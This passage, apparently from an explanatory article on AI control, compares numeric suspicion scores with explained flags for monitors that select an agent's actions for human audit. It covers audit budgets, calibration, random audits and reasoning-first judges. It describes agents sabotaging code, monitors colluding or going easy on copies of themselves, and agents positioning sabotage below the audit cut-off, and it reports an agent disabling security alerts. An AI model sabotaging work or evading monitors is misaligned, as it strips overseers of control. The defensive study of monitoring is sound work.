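# Numeric suspicion scores versus explained flags in AI control monitoring

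## What does an AI monitor report to human auditors?

AI control monitoring is the use of one AI model to watch the work of another, so that people can step in when the work looks harmful. It is part of AI control, a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to get useful work from a capable model even if the model is working against the people who run it. The watched model, called the agent, carries out tasks by taking actions such as writing code or running commands. The watching model, called the monitor, reads those actions and reports how suspicious they look, either as a suspicion score (a number, higher for more suspicious actions) or as a flag (a signal that somebody should look at an action, with or without reasons). A human auditor opens the record of a single action, reads the code and the task it belonged to, and decides whether the agent did something it should not have.

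An audit is a close examination of one action, and it is slow. The audit budget is the number of audits, or the hours of auditors' time, available in a period. A monitor built on a language model can write a paragraph of argument about as easily as it can produce a number, so the operator has to choose whether the monitor gives auditors a number, an explanation, or both. Developers now run AI reviewers that pass some cases to human responders, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one such system.

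### Why people cannot read everything

The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* defines monitoring an agent as watching it work, not just inspecting what it delivers at the end. Agents exist to save human labour, so having a person follow every step would defeat their purpose. Reading the record afterwards takes no less work. The same article reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to go through its data after its agents had got into government websites without authorisation.

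*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI, and found that human review did not keep up. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before they go in. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

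The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary bugs, though He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects. It offers almost no reassurance about sabotage, since a saboteur would pick a flaw that nobody would soon notice and revert. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which describes how developers are coping with the same increase in code to review, warns of fatigue and of shallow or skipped review. It also cites StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code.

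People can stop paying close attention even when they review each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve a command, and users approve 97% of these requests. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the command in one approval request with a plainly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

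A careful engineer guarding a live system might well do better than 13.6%, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing the approval requests with its automated check. Those caveats don't explain the decline over the session as easily. But Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, which suggests that the problem is long runs of routine requests rather than human judgement in general. An auditor who reviews an action because a monitor flagged it is better placed than a tester clicking through a queue.

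A hypothetical operator has agents that perform 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are sabotage. Its five auditors each work eight hours a day and spend 24 minutes on each audit, so they can audit 100 actions a day. Auditing every action at that pace would take 500 auditors. The base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are sabotage, is one in a thousand, so auditors who chose their 100 actions at random would come across a sabotaged one about once every ten days.

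These numbers are rounded to keep the arithmetic easy, and ten acts of sabotage a day is probably far more than most real operators face. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, cautions that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect and that monitors may miss misbehaviour. A week without detected misbehaviour therefore doesn't prove that none occurred.

### Trusted and untrusted monitors

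A trusted monitor is one that the operators judge unlikely to deceive them, usually because it is a weaker model that presumably lacks the ability to plan and sustain a deception. "Trusted" refers only to the monitor's honesty. It can still be wrong, and the weakness that makes it trustworthy also makes it more likely to miss what a stronger agent's code does.

An untrusted monitor is a capable model, often a copy or relative of the agent, that operators cannot assume is honest. Operators might use one anyway because a model as capable as the agent has the best chance of recognizing the purpose of anything subtle the agent writes. However, whatever leads the agent to sabotage its work may also be present in a copy, which could lead to collusion, where the monitor helps the agent against the operators' interests.

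A copy might also be lenient without any such intent. *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves* (2026) reports experiments in which models produced a patch or an action and then rated its correctness or risk from 0 to 10. The experiments presented the work as an unlabelled proposal, as something the model had just produced in the same response, or as its own output from an earlier turn. Control runs held the work fixed and changed only this framing, so differences in quality could not explain differences in the ratings. A copy that runs separately and receives the agent's action as unlabelled text is closest to the first, neutral condition. The bias is therefore a good reason to keep the monitor's conversation separate from the agent's, but it doesn't show that one copy will be lenient toward another.

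The distinction between trusted and untrusted monitors matters for a monitor's explanations as well as its scores. The operator's main worry with a trusted monitor is that its explanation will be sincere but wrong, while an untrusted monitor might also write one designed to mislead.

### One action, four reports

Suppose that somebody asks an agent to repair a failing test of a website's login page. The agent changes about forty lines, and the test passes. One of the changed lines affects login tokens, the small pieces of data by which a browser proves that its user has already logged in. The monitor could report the action in any of these ways:

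| Form of report | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|
| Bare flag | Action 4,312: needs a look. |
| Score | Action 4,312: 87 out of 100. |
| Score with an evidence pointer | Action 4,312: 87 out of 100. File `session.py`, line 212: `if token.expiry is None: return True` |
| Score with an argued explanation | Action 4,312: 87 out of 100. The task was to repair a login test. Line 212 of `session.py` now makes the server accept any token that has no expiry date, so anyone who can make such a token stays logged in for good. The repair did not call for this. The line sits among harmless tidying and looks like a deliberate back door. |

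An auditor who sees only a bare flag knows that the action crossed some threshold, but not whether to review it before or after the other flagged actions. A score lets the auditor rank them. However, a score of 87 out of 100 does not mean an 87% chance of sabotage unless someone has compared the monitor's past scores with audit results.

An evidence pointer is a quotation from the record, or a location in it, that an auditor can check. It comes without an argument or a verdict. Here it saves the auditor from searching through forty lines, and she can confirm in seconds that the quoted line exists. She still has to work out what the line does and whether there was a good reason to write it.

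The last row is an explained flag, which gives the monitor's reasons in words. It mixes different kinds of claims. The auditor can verify that line 212 accepts tokens without an expiry date by reading the code. Checking that the repair did not require the change takes longer, because she has to understand the test. The claim that the line looks like a deliberate back door is a guess about intent, which reading the file can't settle. Perhaps an old version of the company's phone app issues tokens with no expiry date, and the failing test was there to check that the app still worked. In that case the edit may be careless, or even correct. An auditor who gets only the pointer has to think of both the back door and the old app herself, while one who gets the explanation already has the back door suggested to her.

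Real cases can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had disabled security alerts. A user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications. A pointer to the command that disabled the alerts would have been accurate but would have left out the instruction that accounts for it. A second pointer, to the instruction, would have supplied that context without any argument. A good explanation would also have connected the two, but a bad one would have made the agent seem to be deliberately evading detection.

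### Four uses of a monitor's words

When people ask whether a monitor should explain itself, they may have any of four things in mind.

An operator can have the monitor reason before it scores. For the login edit, the monitor works through in writing what the task was and whether tokens are normally issued without expiry dates, before giving the edit a score of 87. This reasoning is meant to improve the score, so auditors don't have to see it. It is useful if the monitor ranks sabotage higher with it than without it.

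Showing reasons to the auditor is a separate decision, and the test is whether auditors reach more correct verdicts in the hours they have. The monitor may write these reasons after it has scored the action, in which case they cannot have influenced the score and may not describe what did. An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the verdict. Faithfulness can matter less than one might expect to an auditor who has the code open. If line 212 does accept tokens that never expire, the auditor has a possible security hole to deal with, whatever raised the score.

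Under another rule, a flag counts only if the monitor can give a reason for it. The monitor has to name something wrong with the login edit before auditors use one of the day's 100 audits on it. This spares them many vague alarms, but they also miss every case in which the score reflected something real that the monitor could not put into words. The rule changes which actions auditors open, even if they never read the reasons.

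Lastly, the operator can store the monitor's reasons without showing them to anyone at the time. Suppose the monitor gave the login edit a 12 in January, and someone found the back door in March. Investigators could check the log to see what the monitor wrote about line 212, if anything. Faithfulness matters a great deal here because the investigators want to know why the monitor failed, and a plausible explanation unrelated to the score would lead them to fix the wrong thing.

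The same paragraph of text can serve all these purposes, which is probably why people confuse them, but evidence for one use is not evidence for the others. Finding that a monitor scores more accurately when it reasons first does not justify showing the reasoning to auditors. If auditors do worse after reading explanations, the operator can hide the explanations and still let the monitor reason.

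### The monitor's two jobs

An operator uses a monitor to select which 100 of the 10,000 actions the auditors open, and to help the auditors judge each one. Anthropic's testers had to do both tasks at once without help, picking the dangerous command out of a stream of routine ones and recognising it as dangerous.

A sorting program uses the monitor's output to choose which actions the auditors examine. It needs something it can compare across 10,000 actions, such as a numeric score. Written explanations would work only if another model turned them into numbers. The natural measure of success is recall at budget, the share of all sabotaged actions that are among those the budget allows the auditors to examine. Explanations can raise recall only indirectly, through reasoning that improves the score or a rule that removes unfounded flags.

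A suspicion score is mainly useful for selecting which actions to audit. If the operator spends the audit budget on the highest-scoring actions, every action the auditor sees has a high score, and the difference between 87 and 91 barely helps her judge them. She needs to find the relevant line, understand what it does, and weigh the innocent reading against the guilty one. A written explanation can help with this, but it can also lead to over-reliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong and doing worse than one would have done alone. The case for explanations may therefore be strong for judging actions but weak for selecting them.

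Choosing what to audit and explaining it also fail differently. If the monitor gives a misleading explanation of the login edit, an auditor still sees the code and may notice that the explanation doesn't fit. If the monitor ranks the edit 101st, nobody opens it or reads the explanation. If eight of the day's ten sabotaged actions reach the auditors and they recognise half of those, the operator catches four. Better explanations could raise that to eight at most, and only a better choice of what to audit could recover the other two.

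## How do suspicion scores decide what gets audited?

The simplest way to use suspicion scores is to audit the actions with the highest ones. The monitor scores each of the hypothetical operator's 10,000 daily actions, a sorting program lists them from most to least suspicious, and the auditors work down the list until their time runs out. This is known as auditing the top *k*, where *k* is the number of audits that the budget allows:

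*k* = auditors' time ÷ time per audit

For the five auditors, *k* is 100. If each audit took 30 minutes instead of 24, perhaps because the auditor had to read a long explanation, *k* would be 80.

Real auditors are less interchangeable than this division implies. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models auditing as matching a limited number of inspectors to a larger number of targets, and allows for human auditors who lack the expertise or authority to examine some targets. If only one of the five auditors can read database code, the team can audit only 20 database changes a day, even when more than 20 are in the top 100.

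### Ranking, ties and yes/no flags

As long as *k* stays at 100, only the order of the scores determines which actions get audited. Suppose the login edit scores 87 and 60 other actions score higher. If the operator halved or squared every score, the edit would still rank 61st and be audited. A monitor whose scores are all far too high does as well as one whose scores are accurate if both rank the actions in the same order.

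Tied scores make a ranking less useful for choosing what to audit. Suppose auditors can check 100 actions, and a monitor scores 40 actions above 90 and another 300 at exactly 90. After auditing the first 40, the auditors can check only 60 of the 300 tied actions. If they choose at random, each tied action has a one-in-five chance of an audit, so if three of them are sabotaged, the auditors will check an average of 0.6 sabotaged actions from that group. The operator can break ties by having the monitor score the tied actions again and averaging the results, or by putting the actions that could do the most damage first.

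A yes/no flag is a score with only two values, so nearly all actions tie. Suppose auditors can check 100 actions, and the monitor flags 500, including eight of the ten sabotaged ones. If the auditors pick 100 of the 500 at random, they will audit only 1.6 of those eight on average. If the monitor flags 60 actions instead, the auditors have no guidance on how to use the other 40 audits. The flag works as well as a score only when the number of flags is close to the number of audits.

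### How many acts of sabotage will the auditors catch?

The number of catches to expect on an average day is a product of three quantities:

expected catches = sabotaged actions × recall at budget × chance that an auditor recognises sabotage

Suppose the top 100 actions include six of the day's ten sabotaged ones, and an auditor who opens a sabotaged action recognises it 70% of the time. Recall at budget is then 0.6, and the operator can expect 10 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 4.2 catches a day. If the same five auditors chose 100 of the day's 10,000 actions at random, recall would be 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01, and they could expect 10 × 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.07 catches a day, which is about one every two weeks and a sixtieth of what they could expect with the ranking.

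Because the quantities multiply, improving one helps more when the others are high. Moving a seventh sabotaged action into the top 100 would raise expected catches from 4.2 to 4.9 if auditors recognised it as often as the first six. They may recognise it less often, because the sabotage that a monitor ranks highest is probably the most blatant, and a better monitor would add subtler cases. If auditors recognised the seventh only 40% of the time, it would add 0.4 catches instead of 0.7.

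Researchers often grade a score by its AUC (area under the curve), which here would be the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC can be misleading when an operator has few auditors. For example, in a list of 10,000 actions, ten of them sabotaged, one monitor might rank six of the sabotaged actions in the top 100 and the other four about halfway down, while another might rank all ten near position 2,000. Both monitors have an AUC of about 0.80, but auditors who can review only the top 100 actions would see six sabotaged actions with the first monitor and none with the second.

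Medical screening has the same problem. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, warn that AUC averages over thresholds no screening programme would use, and that two systems with the same AUC can behave very differently at the threshold a programme does use. The 14 studies they pooled had an average AUC of 0.89, but accuracy varied so much that a new programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that each programme has to test the software on its own patients. An operator would likewise be unwise to rely on a recall figure measured on somebody else's agents.

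### Rare sabotage means many false alarms

In the worked example, 94 of the 100 audited actions are harmless, which can happen even with a good monitor. One audit in 17 finds sabotage, compared with one in a thousand for random audits. But almost all actions are harmless, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the sabotage does.

The effect grows as sabotage gets rarer. The table below assumes 10,000 actions a day and a monitor that flags 90% of sabotaged actions and 1% of harmless ones.

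| Base rate | Sabotaged actions per day | Sabotaged actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 100 | 99.9% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. In the last row, which is probably closest to what a real operator would face, auditors would see about 1,100 false alarms for each real case. A low base rate may also make auditors less likely to recognise sabotage when it appears, much as long runs of routine requests made Anthropic's paid testers less alert.

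Hospital staff can open almost any patient's record, and software raises an alert when an access looks improper, for example when a nurse views a colleague's record. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center had about 1.8 million record accesses and more than 30,000 alerts on a workday. Reviewing those alerts at 24 minutes each would take 1,500 full-time auditors.

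### When the size of the score matters

Scores are calibrated if they match the actual rate of sabotage, so that about 30% of the actions that score 0.3 turn out to be sabotage. A monitor can be perfectly calibrated without ranking actions at all. If it gave every action a score of 0.001, it would be calibrated for this operator, since one action in a thousand is sabotage, but useless for choosing what to audit.

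Calibration starts to matter when some actions could do more harm than others. Suppose one action has a 30% chance of being sabotage and could cost the operator $10,000, while another has a 5% chance and could cost $1 million. The expected losses are $3,000 and $50,000, so the operator should audit the less suspicious action first. Now suppose the monitor understates small probabilities and gives the second action 0.002 instead of 0.05. The ranking by suspicion is still correct, but the second action's expected loss now appears to be only $2,000, so the operator would audit it after the first. If audits differ in length, the operator should also divide each expected loss by the time the audit takes, since two short audits may prevent more harm than one long one.

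An operator that can change the size of its budget needs calibrated scores too. An audit is worth its cost when

chance of sabotage × chance of recognising it × harm prevented > cost of the audit

If an audit costs $40 of an auditor's time, auditors recognize 70% of the sabotage they review, and each catch prevents $10,000 of harm, then an audit breaks even when the chance of sabotage is 40 ÷ 7,000, or about 0.6%. An operator deciding whether to hire a sixth auditor therefore needs to know how likely sabotage is among actions ranked just below the hundredth, which a ranking doesn't show. The extra audits pay for themselves if the chance is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%.

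Monitors are usually calibrated with audit results, but auditors who open only the 100 highest-scoring items don't learn what a low score, such as 12, means. They also see few confirmed cases, about four a day under this example's generous assumptions, so even the high scores take time to calibrate.

### A score that allocates radiologists' time

A large randomised trial has tested this kind of allocation in breast cancer screening. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about five women in a thousand have a cancer that the radiologists can see. The Swedish trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), gave about half of its 105,915 women the standard double reading. For the others, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those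 that scored 10. Two radiologists also read the 0.7% of examinations that the software failed to score. This is a sensible rule for any monitor that sometimes returns no score. The same 16 radiologists worked on both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. With the software, they did 44% fewer readings (61,248 instead of 109,692) and called back almost the same number of women who had no cancer (772, compared with 765 without it).

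Screening could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, those found between screenings, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. The difference may be due to chance, but the result was precise enough to rule out a 20% increase, the trial's preset limit. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, nor did it measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. An Italian guideline panel now suggests using AI to choose between single and double reading, according to Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026) in *European Cancer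 Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

Allocating readings by score explains the saved labour but can hardly explain the extra cancers found. Every woman in the comparison group had two readings, so no examination in the software group got more readings than it would have without the software, and 92% got fewer. The extra detections almost certainly came from how the radiologists read the images. They could see each examination's score, and for scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots on the image. The radiologists turned these marks on only after a first look without them. The marks are more like pointers to evidence than arguments.

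Lång, Josefsson and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, as they explain in the trial's interim analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. They expected readers to miss fewer cancers in examinations they knew to be high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms in the rest. The trial can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. The radiologists were told to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was obviously false, but Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists called back only 38.9% of these women.

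The interim analysis, which covered roughly the first 40,000 women in the software group, also shows how recall grows with the budget in a real screening programme.

| Software's score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations | Running share of all cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of score 10 (9.8 or more) | 490 | 136 | 278 | 56% |
| Rest of score 10 | 2,385 | 72 | 30 | 85% |
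| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | 98% |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | 100% |

The highest-scoring 1.2% of examinations contained 56% of the cancers, and the next 6% contained another 30%. After that, each extra reading found very little. The scores rank the examinations well, but they are not probabilities. Only 7% of the women with the maximum score of 10 had a cancer that the radiologists found.

These shares make the score look somewhat better than it is, because they count only cancers that radiologists found, and radiologists looked hardest where the score was high. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10. If the trial's own interval cancers divided the same way, the share of all cancers with a score of 10 would fall from 85% to roughly 77%. The problem is worse for an operator that measures recall from its own audits, because undetected sabotage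 may never be discovered, whereas an undetected tumour usually is eventually.

MASAI gave a second reading to every examination that scored above a fixed threshold, rather than to a fixed number of examinations. With a threshold, the number of second readings varies. The software was set to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% of the trial's examinations got one. Auditors with fixed hours would be idle on some days and overwhelmed on others. Lowering a threshold catches more, but each further catch takes more reviews. In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) sent every examination that scored 10 to a review meeting, along with those that either of two radiologists had picked out. The meeting's caseload rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of cancers from 105 to 115, or 86 extra cases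 for each extra cancer. A software update can also change what a given threshold catches. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one model and found that the newer gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, and the older to 87.1%. An operator that updates its monitor should therefore set its threshold again.

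### Why auditors keep some audits random

Unlike a tumour, an agent that intends sabotage might adapt to the software that scores it. A rule of auditing exactly the 100 highest-scoring actions gives the agent an obvious target, because any action ranked 101st or lower goes unaudited.

Game theorists have studied this situation since the arms-control debates of the 1960s, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) recount in *Inspection Games*. In an inspection game, an inspector has too few inspections to cover everything, and an opponent decides whether and where to break the rules. A small example shows why the inspector should be unpredictable. Suppose the auditors can cover either login code or billing code on a given day, but not both. Sabotage is worth 10 to the agent in login code and 5 in billing code if undetected, and nothing if detected. If the auditors always cover login code because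 it matters most, the agent sabotages billing code and gets 5 every time. If they cover login code on a random two-thirds of days and billing code on the rest, the most the agent can expect is about 3.3, whether it sabotages login code (10 × 1/3) or billing code (5 × 2/3).

Knowing the two-thirds rule doesn't help the agent as long as it can't predict the day's draw. *Audit Games* (2013) uses the same principle in its model of hospital audits. The auditor commits to a randomised policy that the opponent may learn in full, so security does not depend on keeping the policy secret.

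Yan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Vanderbilt's alerts. They argue that ranking types of alert by how much damage a violation could do is inadequate, because a would-be violator will weigh that damage against the chance of an audit. In their model, the violator's expected payoff is

(1 − *p*) × gain − *p* × penalty − cost of trying

where *p* is the chance of detection. The auditor randomises the order in which alert types get attention and caps the time for each type, so that the violator's best option is as poor as possible. On hospital logs and credit applications, the resulting policies beat simpler rules. The violators in these tests were theoretical ones, however, who knew the policy and always chose their best response to it. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) adds that attackers can't foresee the day's false alarms. An agent could know how a monitor scores and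 still be unsure whether its own action will come 95th or 105th. That uncertainty protects the places around the cut-off, but offers no protection against an agent that can get its sabotage scored well below it.

Economics offers an apparent counterexample, in which a fixed audit rule works against someone with a strong incentive to lie. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that knows its own profit and an investor who can learn it only by paying for an audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract resembles a loan. The firm owes a fixed sum, and the investor audits only when the firm reports earning too little to pay it. A firm that owes 50 and has earned 80 could claim to have earned 20, but that would trigger an audit. It can avoid the audit only by paying the 50 it owes.

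An agent that avoids an audit by getting a low suspicion score pays nothing for it, so the argument for a fixed cut-off does not apply to these scores. Townsend also shows that random audits can leave both parties better off than the best fixed rule, and calls this a major criticism of the fixed rule. Auditing only some of the time costs less, and the risk of an audit can be enough to deter false reports.

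Random audits look less promising for the hypothetical operator than they do in theory. Suppose the operator takes the last ten audits from the top-100 list and spreads them at random over the 9,910 remaining actions. An act of sabotage among those has a 0.1% chance of being audited and a 0.07% chance of being detected. By Yan and colleagues' formula, if an attempt takes no effort or resources, the penalty would have to be about 1,400 times the gain to deter the agent. Nobody knows whether an AI agent weighs penalties this way. A hospital employee fears dismissal, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a model. The operator would also catch less sabotage overall. If the last ten places on the list include a sabotaged action one day in five, dropping those audits loses about 0.14 catches a day, and the random audits add only 0.003.

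Random audits are also the only ones that can show what the monitor misses, but ten a day would find one of its misses only about once a year. Even if 1,000 random audits found no sabotage, up to 0.3% of the actions not on the list, or about 30 a day, could still be sabotage. Random audits can therefore reveal that a monitor has failed badly, but not confirm that it misses only four actions a day.

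Drawing more of the random audits from just below the list helps a good deal. If half of the monitor's misses lie in the 400 places just below the list, ten audits a day drawn from those places would find a miss about once a month. The operator would still need to draw a few audits from further down, or an agent that could reliably get a very low score would be as safe from being audited as before.

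## Does reasoning in words make the monitor's score better?

When an operator audits the highest-scored actions first, the order of the scores determines what gets audited. That order depends partly on how the operator gets scores from the monitor, including whether the monitor reasons in writing about an action before scoring it. Auditors never need to see this reasoning, so it adds only computing and delay. In published experiments, reasoning first tends to raise accuracy on problems that need working out, such as whether a piece of code is correct. But it often makes the ranking worse at the very top, where the few actions that a small audit budget covers are chosen.

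### Four ways to get a number

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call a model that grades other models' work a judge, and they can turn its output into a score in several ways.

The simplest way to get a suspicion score is to ask the monitor to write a number, say from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the written number doesn't show how likely the model was to write a different one.

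If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the operator can ask a yes/no question instead, such as whether an action looks like sabotage, and compare the probabilities of the two answers. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use this formula to score the correctness of answers:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose the probability of "yes" is 3% for the login edit and 0.1% for a change that renames a variable. The model would almost always write "no" for both, but the formula gives the login edit a much higher score.

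A third method applies the same idea to a scale. The operator reads the probability of every allowed score *s* and takes the average:

average score = sum of *s* × P(*s*) over all allowed scores

Lastly, the operator can run the monitor many times with some randomness and count how often it answers "yes". This needs no access to probabilities, but it takes a lot of compute and gives a coarse score. If an action has a 3% chance of a "yes" on each run, ten runs will produce no "yes" 74% of the time, and the action will tie at zero with thousands of harmless ones.

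Repeated runs are more useful when the model reasons first, because each run may follow a different line of argument and its final probabilities reflect only that argument. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared measures of confidence in models that answer questions about images. The probability a model assigned to its own answer was the best-calibrated measure in 13 of 16 tests without reasoning, while agreement among repeated samples was best in 13 of 16 with reasoning. This is only indirect evidence about ranking, since a well-calibrated score can still rank badly.

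### Two actions with the same most likely score

Suppose the monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 5, and its probabilities for two actions are as follows.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login edit | 5% | 50% | 15% | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2.80 |
| Renamed variable | 40% | 55% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 1.65 |

The most likely score is 2 for both the login edit and the renamed variable. If 40 actions score higher and 3,000 tie at 2, the login edit has only a 2% chance of being audited. The average score separates the two actions because it includes the login edit's 30% probability of scoring 4 or 5.

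An average score also doesn't show how likely the highest scores are. An action that is certain to score 3 would rank above the login edit, even though it has no chance of a 4 or 5. An operator worried mainly about serious sabotage might rank actions by the probability of a 4 or 5 instead.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge model's score distribution with its mode, the most likely score. Four models judged pairs of chatbot responses for which people had already chosen the better one. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, largely because the mode produced so many ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, the modes tied on 35% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set. On those pairs, the mean was higher for the better response 69% of the time.

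Ties remained common on a finer scale. With scores from 1 to 99, the mode tied on 24% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, and for GPT-4o the share rose from 17% to 20%. An operator that asks its monitor for a score out of 100 may therefore get far fewer than 100 useful levels.

Later work on averaging, or soft scoring, supports the same conclusion. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested small judges on tasks such as grading summaries and translations, and found that soft scores usually agreed better with human rankings than the single most likely score did. Each of the five scales tested, from 1–3 to 1–100, was the best in at least one of 30 combinations of model and dataset. It seems an operator has to test any scale on its own monitor before adopting it.

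### Reasoning can flatten the top of the list

Wang and colleagues also had each judge score responses with and without first writing a brief explanation. The table gives the judges' accuracy on RewardBench when they scored responses one at a time.

| Judge | Mode, no reasoning | Mode, with reasoning | Mean, no reasoning | Mean, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.1% | 88.0% | 87.4% |
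| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 69.6% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

Reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o's performance but removed most of what Llama-3.1-8B had gained from averaging. This happened because reasoning narrowed the distribution of scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical spread of GPT-4o's scores for a single response fell from 0.103 to 0.039. Once a model has written an argument that an action is harmless, it puts nearly all the probability on the score that fits the argument. It no longer puts the small probability on higher scores that would have ranked the action as more suspicious.

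When judges had to name the better of two responses instead of scoring them, however, the smaller models relied heavily on reasoning. Without it, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter judge fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on a second test set. A monitor that scores each action separately is closer to the scoring task. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and did not average over many reasoning runs. Averaging might have restored some of the lost spread in scores.

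Choosing between two responses is very different from finding ten sabotaged actions among 10,000. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a test closer to that task. It measures how many bad items a classifier catches when it may wrongly flag at most 1% of the good ones. For the hypothetical operator, 1% of harmless actions is about 100 a day, close to its audit budget. The classifiers had to detect unsafe text and, separately, chatbot answers that their source documents did not support.

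Reasoning raised overall accuracy but usually lowered recall at the 1% limit. A version of Llama-3-8B trained to detect unsafe text caught 40.0% of it when answering directly and only 13.8% when reasoning first. Those rates may well not carry over to sabotage, but if they did, the auditors would see about four of the day's ten sabotaged actions with direct scoring and one or two with reasoning.

To find out why, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and read the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless text, that probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. Direct scoring would have ranked the text far down the list, but reasoning ranked it level with unsafe text. The average probability across all the false alarms rose in the same way, partly because a text counts as a false alarm only if its probability ends up high.

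The effect of reasoning also depended on how the researchers obtained the score. These are the average results for QwQ-32B, a model built to reason at length, on nine sets of safe and unsafe text:

| Source of the score | Unsafe text caught without reasoning | Unsafe text caught with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Written score from 0 to 100 | 10.0% | 15.5% |

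An operator that can read only what the monitor writes might therefore do better with reasoning, though neither written score did as well as direct token probabilities. On five of the nine sets, the written score without reasoning caught nothing within the limit, probably because too many harmless texts shared the highest score. This result overstates the problem for an operator with a fixed number of audits, whose auditors could still open some of the tied items at random.

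Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tested whether better training could remove the disadvantage. They had models with up to 32 billion parameters score search results for relevance, and a program sorted the results by score. Scoring without reasoning first produced the better ranking in most settings, although some small models without extra training ranked better when they reasoned. They then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for correct relevant/irrelevant verdicts. In eight of nine tests, the reasoning models' verdicts became at least as accurate as those of the direct models, but their rankings remained worse in all nine.

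A model can classify every item correctly and still rank the items badly, because a ranking also depends on small differences between items in the same class. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model to give its verdict, then its reasoning, then its verdict again in the same words. Ranking documents by the probability of the first verdict scored 72.7 out of 100 on a measure of how well the best documents fill the top ten places, while ranking by the probability of the second scored 68.2.

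Chen and colleagues suggest that fine distinctions get lost when a model has to put them into words. That explanation may be too strong, since the model can still see the original document when it gives its second verdict. Another possible explanation is that models learn to make the final verdict agree with the argument just before it. Either way, recalibrating the scores afterwards is unlikely to help. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that recalibration can't recover distinctions the scores no longer contain. That study also found that some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, kept more of the spread than others, so the loss may depend on how developers train a model to reason.

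### Reasoning helps with problems that need working out

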